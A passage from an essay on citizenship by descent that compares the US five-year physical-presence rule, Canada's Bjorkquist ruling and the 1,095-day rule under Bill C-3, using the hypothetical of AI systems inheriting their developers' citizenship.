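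A developer in London whose private laboratory builds models for the Pentagon could therefore count none of that time, whereas a clerk hired locally by the embassy could count every day on its payroll. This rule does not fit well with the idea that the parent should absorb American customs, since the laboratory might be full of Americans. It makes more sense as a concession to people abroad in public service. It is also easy to apply, because an official can check a payroll more easily than a person's customs.

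A dependent, unmarried son or daughter of such an employee who belongs to the same household can also count the time as presence, even if the employee is a foreigner. The son or daughter must be an American citizen but can be any age. The Department takes "dependent" to mean relying on a parent for more than half of one's support.

### Proof

Parents normally claim citizenship for a child by applying to an American embassy or consulate for a Consular Report of Birth Abroad, which records that the child was a citizen at birth. They have to prove the parent's citizenship, relationship to the child and time in the United States.

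The official need not work out exact dates if the parent obviously has enough time, as someone who lived in the country from 1970 to 1988 would. In a close case, the State Department asks for the dates of every entry and departure. Old passports, school and employment records and tax statements can help, and USCIS also mentions vaccination records and leases. An American consulate's page on *Physical Presence* says that parents must leave out any time abroad, including holidays.

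The State Department counts each calendar year as a year and each calendar month as a month, whatever their length, and then adds the remaining days. In its example of a long stay, 10 September 1987 to 28 July 1991 counts as 3 years, 10 months and 18 days. When the total includes too many separate months and days, the official converts every 30 days into a month and every 12 months into a year. A parent with 6 years, 45 months and 172 days thus has 10 years, 2 months and 22 days.

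The method slightly favors people who make many short visits. Taken literally, it counts 360 separate days as twelve months, and so a full year, although above 365 days the official divides by 365 first. The manual also counts 16 days between 18 February and 5 March 1991 instead of 15, because it wrongly treats 1991 as a leap year. These details don't matter to most families, but they could decide a case like Keller's, which rests on a long series of trips and a margin of days.

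### Four developers

Suppose four American developers each build a system abroad, and each developer is the only parent of their system. The table shows each developer's time in the United States before their system's first run.

| Developer | Total presence | After turning fourteen | Does the system inherit citizenship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived in California until the age of 30 | 30 years | 16 years | Yes |
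| Born in Ohio, left on turning 15 | 15 years | 1 year | No |
| Born in Singapore, spent four nine-month university years in the United States | 3 years | 3 years | No |
| The same, followed by two years' work at an American embassy abroad | 5 years | 5 years | Yes |
| The same university years, followed by two years at a private laboratory in London | 3 years | 3 years | No |

The last three rows describe two people with the same education who differ only in the job they took afterwards. The first appears twice, before and after working at the embassy.

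The Californian developer would easily meet the requirement, even if they had left the United States decades ago and never gone back, because the statute does not require the time spent there to be recent.

The developer from Ohio has three times the required total but fails because too little of that time came after age fourteen. The State Department's manual contains almost the same case, about a parent born on 31 December 1970 who left the country on 1 January 1986 and was nearly a year short of the two required after fourteen. The result seems harsh for someone who spent an entire childhood in Ohio, especially since a person who first arrived at twenty and stayed for five years would pass. The developer can easily fix this before the system is born by spending another year in the United States, all at once or in pieces. If the developer's mother had left Ohio to work at an embassy and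 taken the family with her, the time abroad would already have counted.

The graduate from Singapore falls two years short of the requirement. Time at university counts in full, but only while the student is in the United States, so the three months spent at home each summer do not count.

If the same graduate spends two years at the embassy, the total is exactly five years. If the graduate had flown home for two weeks every Christmas as a student, the total would be eight weeks short and the system would not inherit citizenship. Two years at the London laboratory add nothing, even if an American company owns it.

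The results would be very different for human children with two married American parents. The Californian and the developer from Ohio clearly had a residence in the United States. The graduate probably did too, because in a 1951 case the immigration authorities accepted almost three continuous years at an American college as residence. All the children would then be citizens. The five-year rule matters mainly for families with one American parent, and every lone developer would be in that position.

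### Generations and grandparents

United States law has no explicit generational limit. A citizen who inherited citizenship passes it on under the same conditions as one born in the United States, so each generation of parents must meet the five-year requirement themselves.

The Foreign Service Journal (2013) described a campaign by AARO, an association of Americans living overseas, to let citizens pass on their status without ever having lived in the United States. AARO claimed much of the credit for the 1986 reduction in the residence requirement from ten years to five. The Journal pointed out that removing the requirement entirely would let citizenship pass down indefinitely, as it then did in Italy.

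A citizen parent who lacks the five years can instead apply under section 1433 of the U.S. Code to have a child naturalised, if the child is under eighteen and lives abroad. The child becomes a citizen when naturalised rather than at birth, and does not have to settle in the United States.

Section 1433 requires five years of physical presence, at least two of them after the age of fourteen, but it is less strict than section 1401 in two ways. The time can come after the child's birth, and if the parent does not have enough, the parent's mother or father can meet the requirement instead, if that grandparent is a citizen or was one at death. According to a 2013 chapter of the USCIS manual, *Child Residing Outside of the United States (INA 322)*, the grandparent can count time spent in the country before becoming a citizen.

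For a human family the procedure is inconvenient but manageable. The parent can file the application from abroad. The child must live outside the United States in the parent's legal and physical custody. The child must then enter the country lawfully, for example on a visitor's visa, and still be there lawfully when USCIS approves the application. The last step is an oath of allegiance, which USCIS generally waives for children under fourteen. Children living abroad with a parent in the armed forces can complete the whole process overseas.

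The grandparent rule extends citizenship by only one generation. Suppose a woman lives in Chicago until she is forty, then moves to Lisbon and has a son with a Portuguese husband. The son is American at birth because of her years in Chicago. He never visits the United States, and he has a daughter with his Portuguese wife. The daughter is not American at birth, but her father can use her grandmother's years to have her naturalised during a short visit to the United States. If the daughter also stays in Lisbon and has a child there with a Portuguese husband, her grandmother's years no longer count. The child cannot become a citizen through the family unless the daughter or her father has spent the required five years in the United States.

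Two of the developers might look to section 1433. Keller has five years of presence as of 1 August, and her system will be under eighteen until 2045. The developer from Ohio could rely on a mother who had lived there until middle age. By analogy, both systems would meet the presence requirement.

Keller's system would have trouble meeting the other conditions of section 1433. It would have to enter the United States lawfully and temporarily, but the United States does not issue visitor visas to software, and copying the system's files to a server in Oregon would not count as admission by an immigration officer. The system would also have to be in Keller's legal custody, which family law gives to the parents and guardians of children. The assumption that an existence certificate names Keller as the system's parent does not resolve these problems, so Congress would have to adapt section 1433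 separately.

### The Supreme Court's decisions

A developer who failed the test might ask a court to strike it down. In a brief defending sections 1401 and 1409, the Justice Department argued that Congress has always used residence or physical presence to ensure that a child born abroad has a strong enough connection to the country. The Supreme Court has mostly accepted such conditions.

*Weedin v. Chin Bow* (1927) held that the parent's time in the United States must come before the child's birth, as the State Department already required. The 1952 Act made this explicit with the words "prior to the birth". Keller therefore could not count the days she spent in the United States in late July.

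*Rogers v. Bellei* (1971) gave Congress wide freedom to attach conditions to citizenship by descent, even ones that take citizenship away after birth. But in 1972 Congress reduced the time that people like Aldo Mario Bellei had to spend in the United States from five years to two, and in 1978 it abolished the requirement, so a child who inherits American citizenship today keeps it even without ever visiting the country. The repeal did not restore citizenship to people who had already lost it, but a 1994 law lets them regain it by taking an oath of allegiance.

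The case closest to Keller's is *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017). José Morales was an American citizen from Puerto Rico who left for the Dominican Republic in 1919, twenty days before his nineteenth birthday, to work for a sugar company. His son, Luis Ramón Morales-Santana, was born there in 1962 to unmarried parents, so the old ten-year rule applied. The father had the ten years but was twenty days short of the five required after the age of fourteen. Twenty days of work for the American government would have made up the difference, but his work for a private company did not count.

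An unmarried American mother would have needed only one continuous year in the United States. Morales-Santana, whom the government was trying to deport, argued that this was sex discrimination, and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Ginsburg's opinion traced the difference to an old assumption that an unmarried mother is her child's natural guardian and that an unmarried father will have little to do with the child. The government argued that the shorter period protected the children of unmarried mothers from statelessness, but the Court found little evidence that Congress had this in mind.

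The Court could then make the rules equal either by letting fathers use the one-year rule or by making mothers meet the longer one. Ginsburg concluded that Congress would have preferred to keep the general rule and drop the exception, so the five-year requirement would apply to unmarried mothers in future. USCIS applies it to births from 12 June 2017, the date of the decision. Because the Court did not extend the one-year rule to fathers, Morales-Santana was not a citizen, even though he had won the constitutional argument.

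This precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants to challenge a parental presence rule, because a claimant who proves the rule unfair may only make it stricter for someone else. But the remedy followed from the structure of this statute, in which the shorter period was an exception to a longer one, and courts elsewhere need not do the same. An Ontario court, for example, struck down Canada's generational limit in 2023 without imposing a stricter rule on anyone.

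### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The five-year rule has not changed during two busy years in American citizenship law. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center's *Chart A* (2026), a guide for lawyers updated in February, still lists five years of presence, two of them after the age of fourteen, and no retention requirement.

The Trump administration has concentrated on children born inside the United States. After losing *Trump v. Barbara* in June 2026, President Trump signed another executive order on 6 August, aimed at "birth tourism". Citing Reuters, the children's advocate Bruce Lesley reported in *A Child’s Citizenship Does Not Depend on a Parent’s Paperwork* (2026) that the State Department was drafting guidance that would make parents prove their own citizenship or immigration status before a child born in the United States could get a passport.

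Parents claiming citizenship by descent for a child already have to prove their own citizenship, so the draft would add little directly to what they must show, but it could affect the next generation. When a parent's citizenship is unclear, USCIS officers must settle it before they consider the child's claim, tracing it back to the grandparents if necessary. A developer born in Miami to visiting parents could have spent the required number of days in the United States and still face a dispute over whether they had American citizenship to pass on.

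## What the Ontario court decided in Bjorkquist

Keller's claim failed because she was 27 days short. Under the Canadian law in force from April 2009 until December 2025, the number of days would not have mattered. A Canadian who was born abroad and inherited citizenship could not normally pass it to a child also born abroad, however long the parent had lived in Canada. In *Bjorkquist v. Attorney General of Canada* (2023), an Ontario judge held that this first-generation limit violated the constitutional rights of Canadians born abroad.

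### Losing citizenship at 28

Canada's earlier limit, under the Citizenship Act of 1977, was milder. Citizenship could pass to any number of generations born abroad, but from the second generation onwards it expired on the person's 28th birthday. To keep it, the person had to apply before then and either have lived in Canada for the previous year or have some other substantial connection to the country.

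This retention requirement did not reliably stop citizenship from passing from generation to generation. Becklumb (2008) explained to members of Parliament in *Bill C-37* that people who never applied could still pass on citizenship if they had children before turning 28. A family whose members always had children at 25 could have kept passing it on indefinitely.

Some people also lost their citizenship without ever having heard of the requirement. The first losses came on 15 February 2005, 28 years after the Act took effect, and the government had no way of contacting those at risk. Lois Harder, a political scientist who later gave expert evidence in *Bjorkquist*, wrote in The Conversation that officials enforced the rule inconsistently. Those who lost their citizenship were among the "lost Canadians", a larger group of people who had believed they were citizens until they applied for a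 document and learned that they were not.

### Lebanon and the 2009 amendment

Canada evacuated many of its citizens from Lebanon in the summer of 2006, during a month-long war between Israel and Hezbollah. According to CTV News' *Denial of citizenship for kids of foreign-born Canadians unconstitutional, judge rules*, the evacuation led people to question whether the evacuees were really Canadian. Critics called them "citizens of convenience", meaning people who lived elsewhere and used their citizenship only when they needed help.

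The government responded with Bill C-37, which took effect on 17 April 2009. The bill gave citizenship to most of the lost Canadians, but it also replaced the rule about turning 28 with the first-generation limit, in section 3(3) of the Citizenship Act. Harder describes the limit as what it took to pass the rest of the bill. The minister responsible, Diane Finley, said it would "protect the value of Canadian citizenship" by ensuring that citizens had a real connection to the country.

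The limit did not measure connection to Canada, however. Suppose three Canadians work in Singapore, and each has a child there with a foreign partner. The first was born in Toronto, left at one month old and never went back. The second was born in Delhi, was naturalised in Canada at thirty and left a year later. The third, Claire Roy, was born in Buffalo to parents from Toronto, who took her home when she was a week old. She lived in Toronto until she was thirty. The first two could pass on their citizenship, but Roy could not.

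The law made an exception for families in which a parent was working abroad for the Canadian armed forces, the federal government or a province. Unlike the American exception, it did not cover locally hired staff.

Becklumb warned that the limit would leave some children stateless. The minister had to grant them citizenship, but only if they applied before turning 23, had always been stateless, had no convictions for certain security offences and had lived in Canada for three of the previous four years. Weinmann (2017), in *Cutting the Ties*, doubted that this would help many people, since a stateless child would first have to get into Canada. Weinmann also found the Canadian limit stricter than those in the European Union, where countries that restricted citizenship by descent abroad left some way of keeping it.

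In 2008 the Canadian Senate committee that studied the bill called the limit "arbitrary and unfair". It approved the bill but asked the government to replace the limit later with some measure of attachment that did not depend on place of birth.

### Seven families

Twenty-three people from seven families brought the case in December 2021. In each family, the grandparent generation was born or naturalised in Canada, and the parent and child generations were born abroad. Harder writes that the parents had all lived in Canada for many years and either thought of it as home or planned to return.

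Emma Kenyon and her husband, both Canadians born abroad who had grown up in Canada, were working in Hong Kong when she became pregnant during the pandemic. Officials told her that the child would be Canadian only if she gave birth in Canada. Doing so would have meant travelling late in pregnancy, missing work and managing without a doctor or public health coverage. Victoria Maruyama, who lived in Japan, would have had to give up her job there and pay for her own medical care in Canada, according to Harvey Law Corporation's *Ontario’s superior court of justice found the second-generation cut-off rule unconstitutional*. At least one of the children in the case was born stateless.

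Alexander and Kane note in *Statelessness, Gender, and Intersectionality in Bjorquist et al v Attorney General* that neither side disputed these facts. The families added Harder's evidence on the history of Canadian citizenship law. The government relied mainly on the purposes of the limit and the other ways the children could become citizens. It also argued that nobody has a constitutional right to Canadian citizenship.

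The government tried to keep some of the claims out of court by arguing that the children who were foreigners living abroad had too little connection to Canada to invoke one of the rights at issue. Justice Jasmine Akbarali thought this was circular, because the law they were challenging was the only reason they were foreigners.

### Equality

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms is the part of the constitution that protects individual rights. Section 15 forbids discrimination on grounds that include national origin and sex. Law Times' *Lost Canadians ruling 'a landmark case on sex discrimination,' says lawyer* explains that a court first asks whether the law draws a distinction on one of these grounds, and then whether the distinction creates a disadvantage by perpetuating prejudice or stereotypes.

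Akbarali interpreted national origin to include a person's country of birth. Citizens born in Canada could pass citizenship to children born abroad, but those who were born abroad and had inherited their citizenship could not. She concluded that the second group held "a lesser class of citizenship", in a passage quoted in Holthe Law's *No More Second-Class Canadian Citizens*. Citizens in that group also had no automatic right to return to live in Canada with their children.

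On the second step, Akbarali found that the limit reinforced an old prejudice. Harder gave evidence of a long history of sexist and racist rules about who could inherit citizenship. Akbarali considered "Canadians of convenience" a term of abuse, and thought an inflexible rule based on it treated everyone born abroad as someone who would take from Canada and give nothing back.

She also found that the limit discriminated against women born abroad in a way it did not against men. Kenyon's husband could not have carried the pregnancy or taken on its medical risks. Pregnancy also tended to come while the women were establishing their careers, which made moving to Canada harder.

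Canadian courts can find discrimination even when a law harms only part of a protected group. That matters to the finding on national origin, which could be challenged because the limit did not simply divide people by birthplace. It let naturalised citizens pass on citizenship, though most of them were also born abroad. Someone like Roy cannot join that group, because a person who is already a citizen cannot be naturalised.

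### The right to live in Canada

Section 6 of the Charter gives every citizen the right to enter, remain in and leave Canada. The parents could still return themselves, but the limit denied their children citizenship, so a parent who wanted to move back had to get permission for the child or leave the child behind. Akbarali held that this interfered with the parents' right to live in Canada, and that it was unrealistic to expect women to avoid the problem by returning to give birth.

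This reasoning needs a limit, because a Canadian with a foreign husband also has to get permission for him to live in Canada. If section 6 protected a citizen's wish to bring home anyone they loved, much of immigration law would be in doubt. The parents' case differs because a small child depends on them and cannot stay behind.

The families lost on section 7, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. They argued that the limit deprived parents of the right to raise their children in Canada, and children of the right to be raised there by their parents. Akbarali found that the law had not separated any family or prevented parents from bringing up their children. This is compatible with her conclusion on section 6, though there is a slight tension between the two. The limit restricted where Kenyon's family could live together, but she could still raise her son in Hong Kong.

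### The government's justification

A law that limits Charter rights can be upheld under section 1 if the government shows that the limit is reasonable and justified. The law must serve an important aim and restrict the right as little as possible, and its harm must not outweigh its benefits.

The government said it wanted to limit automatic citizenship and protect the value of being Canadian. According to Harvey Law Corporation, Akbarali found these aims symbolic, vague and unsupported by evidence. Holthe Law's account suggests instead that the aims may have been legitimate but the limit was a disproportionate way to pursue them. The difference could matter if a future government defends another limit with the same aims.

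On either account, the limit failed because it applied to everyone born abroad, regardless of their ties to Canada. Akbarali accepted that a simple rule is clearer, but clarity did not justify treating people who had grown up in Canada as if they had no ties to it. Parliament had other options. The families pointed to more flexible laws in the United States, Britain and Australia, and Parliament was already considering a bill that would have let parents qualify through time spent in Canada.

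The government also argued that the limit did little harm because the families had other routes to citizenship. Parents could sponsor a child for permanent residence, and the child could then apply for citizenship like any other immigrant. The minister could also grant citizenship in cases of special hardship. Akbarali found sponsorship slow and ministerial grants too discretionary, and described the process as "error-riddled". A route that depends on an official's discretion is also a poor substitute for the citizenship that other citizens' children have from birth.

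This is the most convincing part of the judgment. The government wanted citizens to have a real connection to Canada, but its rule accepted the person who left Toronto at one month old and rejected Roy. Weinmann offers a better argument for generational limits, which is that people who will never live under a country's laws should not help choose its government. But that argument also supports a test of ties, and Weinmann concludes that people with a genuine link should be able to keep their citizenship.

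### The parent's rights and the child's

Akbarali's findings on equality and mobility both concern the parents, who held a lesser class of citizenship and could not easily move home. The section 7 claim, which depended most directly on the children's own rights, failed. The children became citizens because that was the way to stop the law from discriminating against their parents.

This is why the government's argument that there is no constitutional right to citizenship did not help it. The parents were already citizens and were asking for the same power to pass on citizenship that other citizens had. In *Rogers v. Bellei*, by contrast, the claimant was defending his own citizenship.

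Because the court focused on the parent, a developer could argue that the limit violated the developer's own rights without having to show that an AI system has Charter rights. The system would still have to be a person under the Citizenship Act to receive citizenship.

### A developer born abroad

No court has considered a claim like this. Suppose the 2009 limit were still in force and Claire Roy, instead of having a child in Singapore, had built an AI system and first run it in a data centre there. On the assumptions set out earlier, the system was born in Singapore and Roy is its only parent. It would not inherit her citizenship, but it would if she had been born in Toronto.

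Roy's best argument would be about national origin. The law would treat her worse than a colleague because of where her mother gave birth, based on the same insulting assumption that people born abroad have no real tie to Canada. It would disregard her thirty years in Toronto, just as it disregarded Kenyon's upbringing in Canada.

But the limit seems to place little burden on her. Kenyon had to choose between protecting her work and health in Hong Kong and securing her son's citizenship. Roy could stay in Singapore without missing work, rent a server in Montreal and run the finished system there before running it anywhere else. Since the data centre determines the place of birth, the system would have a claim to Canadian citizenship by birthplace. If the law instead treated the place where the developer works as the birthplace, she would have to fly to Canada, but only for an afternoon rather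 than the last weeks of a pregnancy.

Some developers would find this harder because a client's contract or a local law might require the system to stay in Singapore from the start. They would then have to choose between the job and the system's nationality. But this would be a commercial problem and would affect men and women alike, so the finding on sex discrimination would not apply.

The mobility argument would be weaker still. Roy could return to Toronto, leave the system running in Singapore, and keep working with it every day over the internet. In this respect an AI system is more like the foreign husband than the child, and most people would find it easier to leave than a husband, because it would not need Roy to care for it in person.

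The government might also have a stronger justification, because a developer could build dozens of separate systems a year, each with its own claim, while human parents have only a few children. Officials could estimate how many citizens this would create and what they would cost, and those estimates would be more persuasive than a general appeal to the value of citizenship. The government would still have to explain why its rule didn't consider Roy's ties to Canada when it could have measured them.

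Roy would therefore have a respectable argument about equal status but little else. A court might accept it, but Roy's case would lack most of what made the limit seem cruel in *Bjorkquist*.

### Two more years under the old law

Akbarali declared the limit invalid but suspended the declaration for six months to give Parliament time to replace it. She exempted some of the families immediately, so their children became citizens. She refused to award damages because she was not convinced that the government had acted negligently or in bad faith, but ordered it to pay $275,000 towards the families' legal costs. Kim reports in *Ontario Court makes landmark ruling on Canada’s Citizenship Act* that Akbarali also invited other parents who had children abroad during this period to seek the same exemption.

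Unlike the US Supreme Court in *Morales-Santana*, Akbarali left the choice of a new rule to the legislature, and Parliament took much longer than six months to make it. On 22 January 2024 the government announced that it would not appeal, and it later explained that the limit had "unacceptable consequences" for some families (IRCC, the federal immigration department, *Bjorkquist et al and First Generation Limit Interim Measure*, 2024).

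In May 2024 the government introduced Bill C-71, which would have let a Canadian born abroad pass on citizenship after spending three years in Canada. According to Pryce's *Legislative Summary Report* (2024), the Liberals, the New Democrats and the Bloc Québécois all spoke in favour of it when debate resumed that September. The Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that 115,000 people might claim citizenship over five years, at a cost of about $20.8 million. But on 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he intended to resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and caused the bill to lapse.

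Meanwhile the government kept returning to court for more time:

| Extension granted | New deadline | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 9 August 2024 | Bill C-71 was less than a month old, and the judge wanted a better plan for hardship cases |
| August 2024 | 19 December 2024 | The plan satisfied her, and she expected a new law by the deadline |
| December 2024 | 19 March 2025 | Parliament had not passed the bill |
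| March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | The bill had lapsed |
| April 2025 | 20 November 2025 | Parliament had lost time to the prorogation and an election |
| Later in 2025 | 20 January 2026 | A new bill, C-3, had not yet taken effect |

The government mainly argued that striking down the limit without replacing it would allow citizenship to pass down indefinitely. The Attorney General of Canada's *Respondent's Factum* (2025), the government's written argument for the March hearing, added that many people would automatically become Canadians, including some who did not want to because their own countries forbid dual citizenship, and that they would have no simple way to renounce it. The government asked for another twelve months, but the judge at first gave it only until 25 April.

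In May 2024, while the limit remained in force, the government began offering ministerial grants of citizenship to people affected by it, but only in urgent cases. By early February 2025 the department had received 1,170 applications and accepted 355 for urgent consideration. Of those accepted, 82 had received citizenship and none had been refused. In March 2025 the minister extended the offer to non-urgent cases. The grants relied on the same discretionary power that Akbarali had found inadequate as a defence of the limit. She accepted it as a temporary remedy, which is a lower standard, but families still depended on an official's decision.

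Bill C-3 received royal assent on 20 November 2025 and replaced the limit the following month with a requirement of 1,095 days in Canada.

### How far the ruling reaches

A single trial judge decided *Bjorkquist*, so the decision does not bind appeal courts or courts in other provinces. Because the government did not appeal, no higher court has reviewed its reasoning. The government nevertheless changed the law for the whole country, so the decision has had more practical effect than one would expect from a trial decision.

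Even if the declaration had taken effect, the limit would still have applied to children adopted abroad, according to IRCC's *Ontario Superior Court of Justice’s Decision on First Generation Limit* (2024). People who had lost their citizenship at 28 would not have regained it either.

Akbarali recognised that the limit could leave children stateless, but Alexander and Kane regret that she did not consider Canada's duties under the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness. The families had not argued that making someone stateless itself violated the Charter. An AI system that no country recognised as a national could not rely on *Bjorkquist* to claim Canadian citizenship on the ground that it was stateless.

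Akbarali objected to a rule that disregarded a parent's ties to Canada, but she did not hold that every limit on citizenship by descent is unlawful. A rule that measures those ties is much easier to defend. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-3* (2025) argues that a requirement of three years' presence is clear and suited to its purpose, but concedes that it may be harder to meet for people whose families suffered under earlier discrimination. Before 1977, a Canadian woman married to a foreigner could not pass citizenship to a child born abroad. Her son might have become a citizen only in 2009, after growing up elsewhere, and would then be less likely to have the three years in Canada he needed to pass citizenship to his own children.

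## Canada's 1,095-day rule since December 2025

Under the 2009 limit, Claire Roy could not pass her Canadian citizenship to a child born abroad because she was born in Buffalo, even though she had lived in Toronto for thirty years. Bill C-3 replaced that limit on 15 December 2025. A Canadian born abroad can now pass citizenship to a child born abroad after spending 1,095 days in Canada, so Roy's thirty years, about ten times the requirement, now qualify her.

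The government calls a parent's 1,095 days in Canada a "substantial connection" to the country. That phrase appears in the summary of *An Act to amend the Citizenship Act (2025)* but not in section 3 of the Citizenship Act, where the test requires only the days. An official therefore cannot give a parent credit for speaking French, having family in Halifax or planning to move back.

### Working through a claim

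For a child born abroad to at least one Canadian parent, the rules in the Minister of Justice's *Citizenship Act* (1985) come down to four steps:

1. Was a Canadian parent born in Canada, or naturalised there before the child's birth? If so, the child is a citizen and nobody counts days.
2. If not, was the child born before 15 December 2025? If so, the child is a citizen, however many generations of the family were born abroad.
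3. If the child was born on or after that date, was a parent or grandparent working abroad in public service at the relevant time? If so, the child is a citizen without a day count.
4. If not, had a Canadian parent spent at least 1,095 days in Canada before the birth? If so, the child is a citizen, and otherwise not.

The second step gives citizenship to people whom the 2009 limit excluded and treats them as citizens from birth. Bill C-3 also restored citizenship to those who had lost it at 28. The death of a parent or grandparent before the law changed does not disqualify a descendant. New citizens who do not want the status can give it up through a simplified procedure, according to IRCC, the immigration department.

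Siblings can differ in citizenship depending on whether they were born before or after the rule took effect. CIC News' *You’re Canadian under Bill C-3, but your future children might not be* (2026) gives the example of Marie, a Canadian who has never lived in Canada. Her son Luc, born in 2023, is a citizen, but a daughter born in 2027 would not be.

The Government of Canada's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee, gives two reasons for not applying the day count to earlier births. Parents could not have known about the requirement while they still had time to meet it, and a retroactive rule might have created a new group of lost Canadians.

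### What the days measure

Canada's requirement is easier to meet than the American one. It requires three years instead of five, and none of that time has to come after the parent's fourteenth birthday. A parent who lived in Vancouver from birth until age four and never returned meets the requirement.

The 1,095-day rule is also easier to meet than the test for immigrants. Applicants for naturalisation need the same number of days, but must accumulate them within the five years before they apply, while a parent passing on citizenship can count days from any time before the child's birth. Most adult applicants for naturalisation must also show that they know English or French and understand the responsibilities of citizenship.

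If both parents are Canadians born abroad, only one of them needs 1,095 days in Canada. The Act's test is whether either parent had reached that total, so parents with 800 days each apparently could not combine them to meet it.

In a June 2025 debate, Eric Duncan, a Conservative member of Parliament, questioned whether 1,095 non-consecutive days amounted to a substantial connection. He also feared that citizenship could continue through several generations of families living abroad (openparliament.ca, 2025).

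The objection to the word "substantial" is reasonable. A girl who lives in Texas but spends every July and August with her grandparents in Nova Scotia will have 1,116 days by the time she turns eighteen. She can then pass on Canadian citizenship without ever having lived in Canada. The concern about later generations is weaker, because her children will need 1,095 days of their own to pass it on. The government let parents add up separate visits because it wanted to include people like her, who live abroad but keep coming back.

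### Parents in public service

Bill C-3 kept the exception for children born while a parent is working abroad in public service. The exception also covers the next generation. For example, if a diplomat from Ottawa had a daughter while posted to London, the daughter can pass on citizenship even if she has never been to Canada.

The Canadian exception removes the day count, whereas the American one only adds days to the parent's total. Whether the Canadian exception applies depends on the date of the birth. A Canadian soldier stationed in Latvia needs no days if the child is born during the posting. If the soldier leaves the army, stays in Latvia and has the child a week later, the exception no longer applies.

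Bill C-3 also kept the narrow route to citizenship for stateless children.

### Two developers in London

No Canadian law applies these rules to AI systems. Under the assumptions set out earlier, a system has one parent, its developer, and is born when it first runs after training.

Tom Byrne was born in Toronto. His parents took him to London when he was four months old, and he has never gone back. On 1 June 2026 he first runs a system in a London data centre. The system inherits his citizenship at the first step, however little time he has spent in Canada. An American born in Boston with the same history could not pass on citizenship, because the United States requires five years' residence even from citizens born there.

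Nadia Fraser was born in London to a mother from Winnipeg. She studied in Montreal for four years, spending 273 days there each year and going home every summer, and has not otherwise been to Canada. She also first runs a system in London on 1 June 2026. Because she was born abroad, the date is after 15 December 2025 and nobody in her family was in public service, the system is Canadian only if she had spent at least 1,095 days in Canada. Her four years add up to 1,092 days, three too few, so the system is not Canadian.

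Section 3 has no rule for counting days of arrival and departure, so with a total this close, officials would have to decide how to treat them. If Fraser left her travel days out of the 273, counting them would add eight days and bring her to 1,100. If she already included them, she is three days short. She could then ask the minister for a special grant of citizenship, but such a grant is discretionary, and the judge in *Bjorkquist* thought that kind of discretion inadequate.

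Later in June, Fraser spends another week in Montreal, which takes her to 1,099 days. A new system that she first runs in London on 1 July inherits her citizenship. The system from 1 June is still not a citizen, because she had to reach 1,095 days before its birth, and copying or retraining it does not count as a new birth.

Adopted children receive citizenship by grant, and for adoptions since 15 December 2025, a parent born abroad needs 1,095 days in Canada before the adoption rather than before the birth. If a future law treated Fraser as an adoptive parent, she could therefore meet the requirement after running the system, by spending the week in Montreal before adopting it. The requirement would also matter in the next generation because, according to the Government of Canada's guide for adoptive parents, people who receive citizenship this way usually need 1,095 days in Canada themselves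 before they can pass it on abroad.

Fraser might complain that the law still treats her worse than Byrne because of where she was born. He needs no more than the four months he has spent in Canada, while she falls short after almost three years there. This is awkward for a government that defends the rule as a test of connection. But the law now gives her a way to qualify, unlike the limit that the Ontario court struck down. A court might also be reluctant to intervene because the law could treat them equally by requiring 1,095 days from Byrne as well, which would not help Fraser.

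Nobody seems to have brought such a challenge by early December 2026, and Parliament does not appear to have amended the rule. Few families have had reason to sue, because the oldest child subject to the day count was only eight months old in August (CIC News, 2026).

### A system born in December 2025

Fraser's cousin Owen was also born in London to a Canadian parent, but he has never been to Canada. He finished training a system on 28 November 2025 and first ran it in London on 12 December. He released it to the public on 20 January 2026 and registered it on 2 March.

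If the system's birth is its first run, it was born three days before the cutoff and is Canadian. It is also Canadian if its birth is the end of training. If its birth is its release or registration, Owen needs 1,095 days (three years) in Canada for the system to be Canadian, and he has none.

A later birth date was better for Ruth Keller, the American developer in Lisbon, because she was still accumulating days, but Owen needs an earlier one. To prevent manipulation, a legislature would therefore have to guard against both backdating and delay.

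The exemption for older births could cover AI systems that already exist. Suppose a developer in Denver learns in 2026 that her great-great-grandmother came from Quebec, and the Canadian government confirms that the developer is a citizen. In law she has been one since birth. A system she first ran in 2023 therefore had a Canadian parent at the time, although she didn't know it, and would inherit her citizenship however little time she had spent in Canada. If Canada recognised AI systems as persons and left the rest of the Act unchanged, it could gain a large number of such citizens at once. Parliament could avoid this by recognising only systems first run after the law recognising them took effect.

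### The first year

The government had not expected many human claims either. In the three years after the 2009 reforms, it never received more than 2,400 applications a year from lost Canadians. In October 2025 it forecast that Bill C-3 would affect tens of thousands of people without causing a surge in applications. It set aside the Parliamentary Budget Officer's estimate of 115,000 people.

By August 2026, more than 6,100 people had received proof of citizenship under the new rules (Otis, 2026, *More than 6,000 granted Canadian citizenship proof under new rules*). As of 31 May, people born in the United States accounted for 51% of approvals, followed by those born in Mexico (20.5%) and Bolivia (6.1%). The Latin American figures probably reflect Mennonite families whose ancestors left the Canadian prairies in the 1920s. An immigration consultant told Otis that many Americans were responding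 to politics at home as well as to the change in Canadian law.

The queue has grown much faster than the number of approvals. Percival (2026), in *Americans face major delays in claiming Canadian citizenship*, reported in November that 139,200 people were waiting for a decision, more than three times as many as when the law changed. The estimated wait for a certificate rose throughout the year:

| Date | Estimated wait |
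|---|---|
| May 2025 | 5 months |
| Start of 2026 | 10 months |
| July 2026 | 19 months |
| August 2026 | 25 months |
| September 2026 | 33 months |
| November 2026 | 35 months |

Officials finalised 5,705 applications in September, the highest monthly total since the department began publishing comparable figures in June. Even at that rate, they would need about two years to clear the queue if nobody else applied. Some people in the queue presumably have claims unrelated to Bill C-3, but it has grown by more than 90,000 people in less than a year, so the forecast was badly wrong.

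A certificate proves citizenship but does not grant it, so most of the people waiting under the new rules are already Canadians if the facts in their applications are correct. However, they cannot get a passport without a certificate. Cédric Marin, a citizenship lawyer in Ottawa, told Percival that some Americans who had been invited to immigrate through the ordinary process now had to wait for a decision on their citizenship. He wants the government to let applicants live and work in Canada while they wait.

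### The recall in June

On 13 June 2026 the immigration department told some people who had already received certificates to surrender them. The letters said the recipients had not supplied records from the original authorities, or had not explained their attempts to get them. Recipients with Canadian passports had fifteen days to return the passports.

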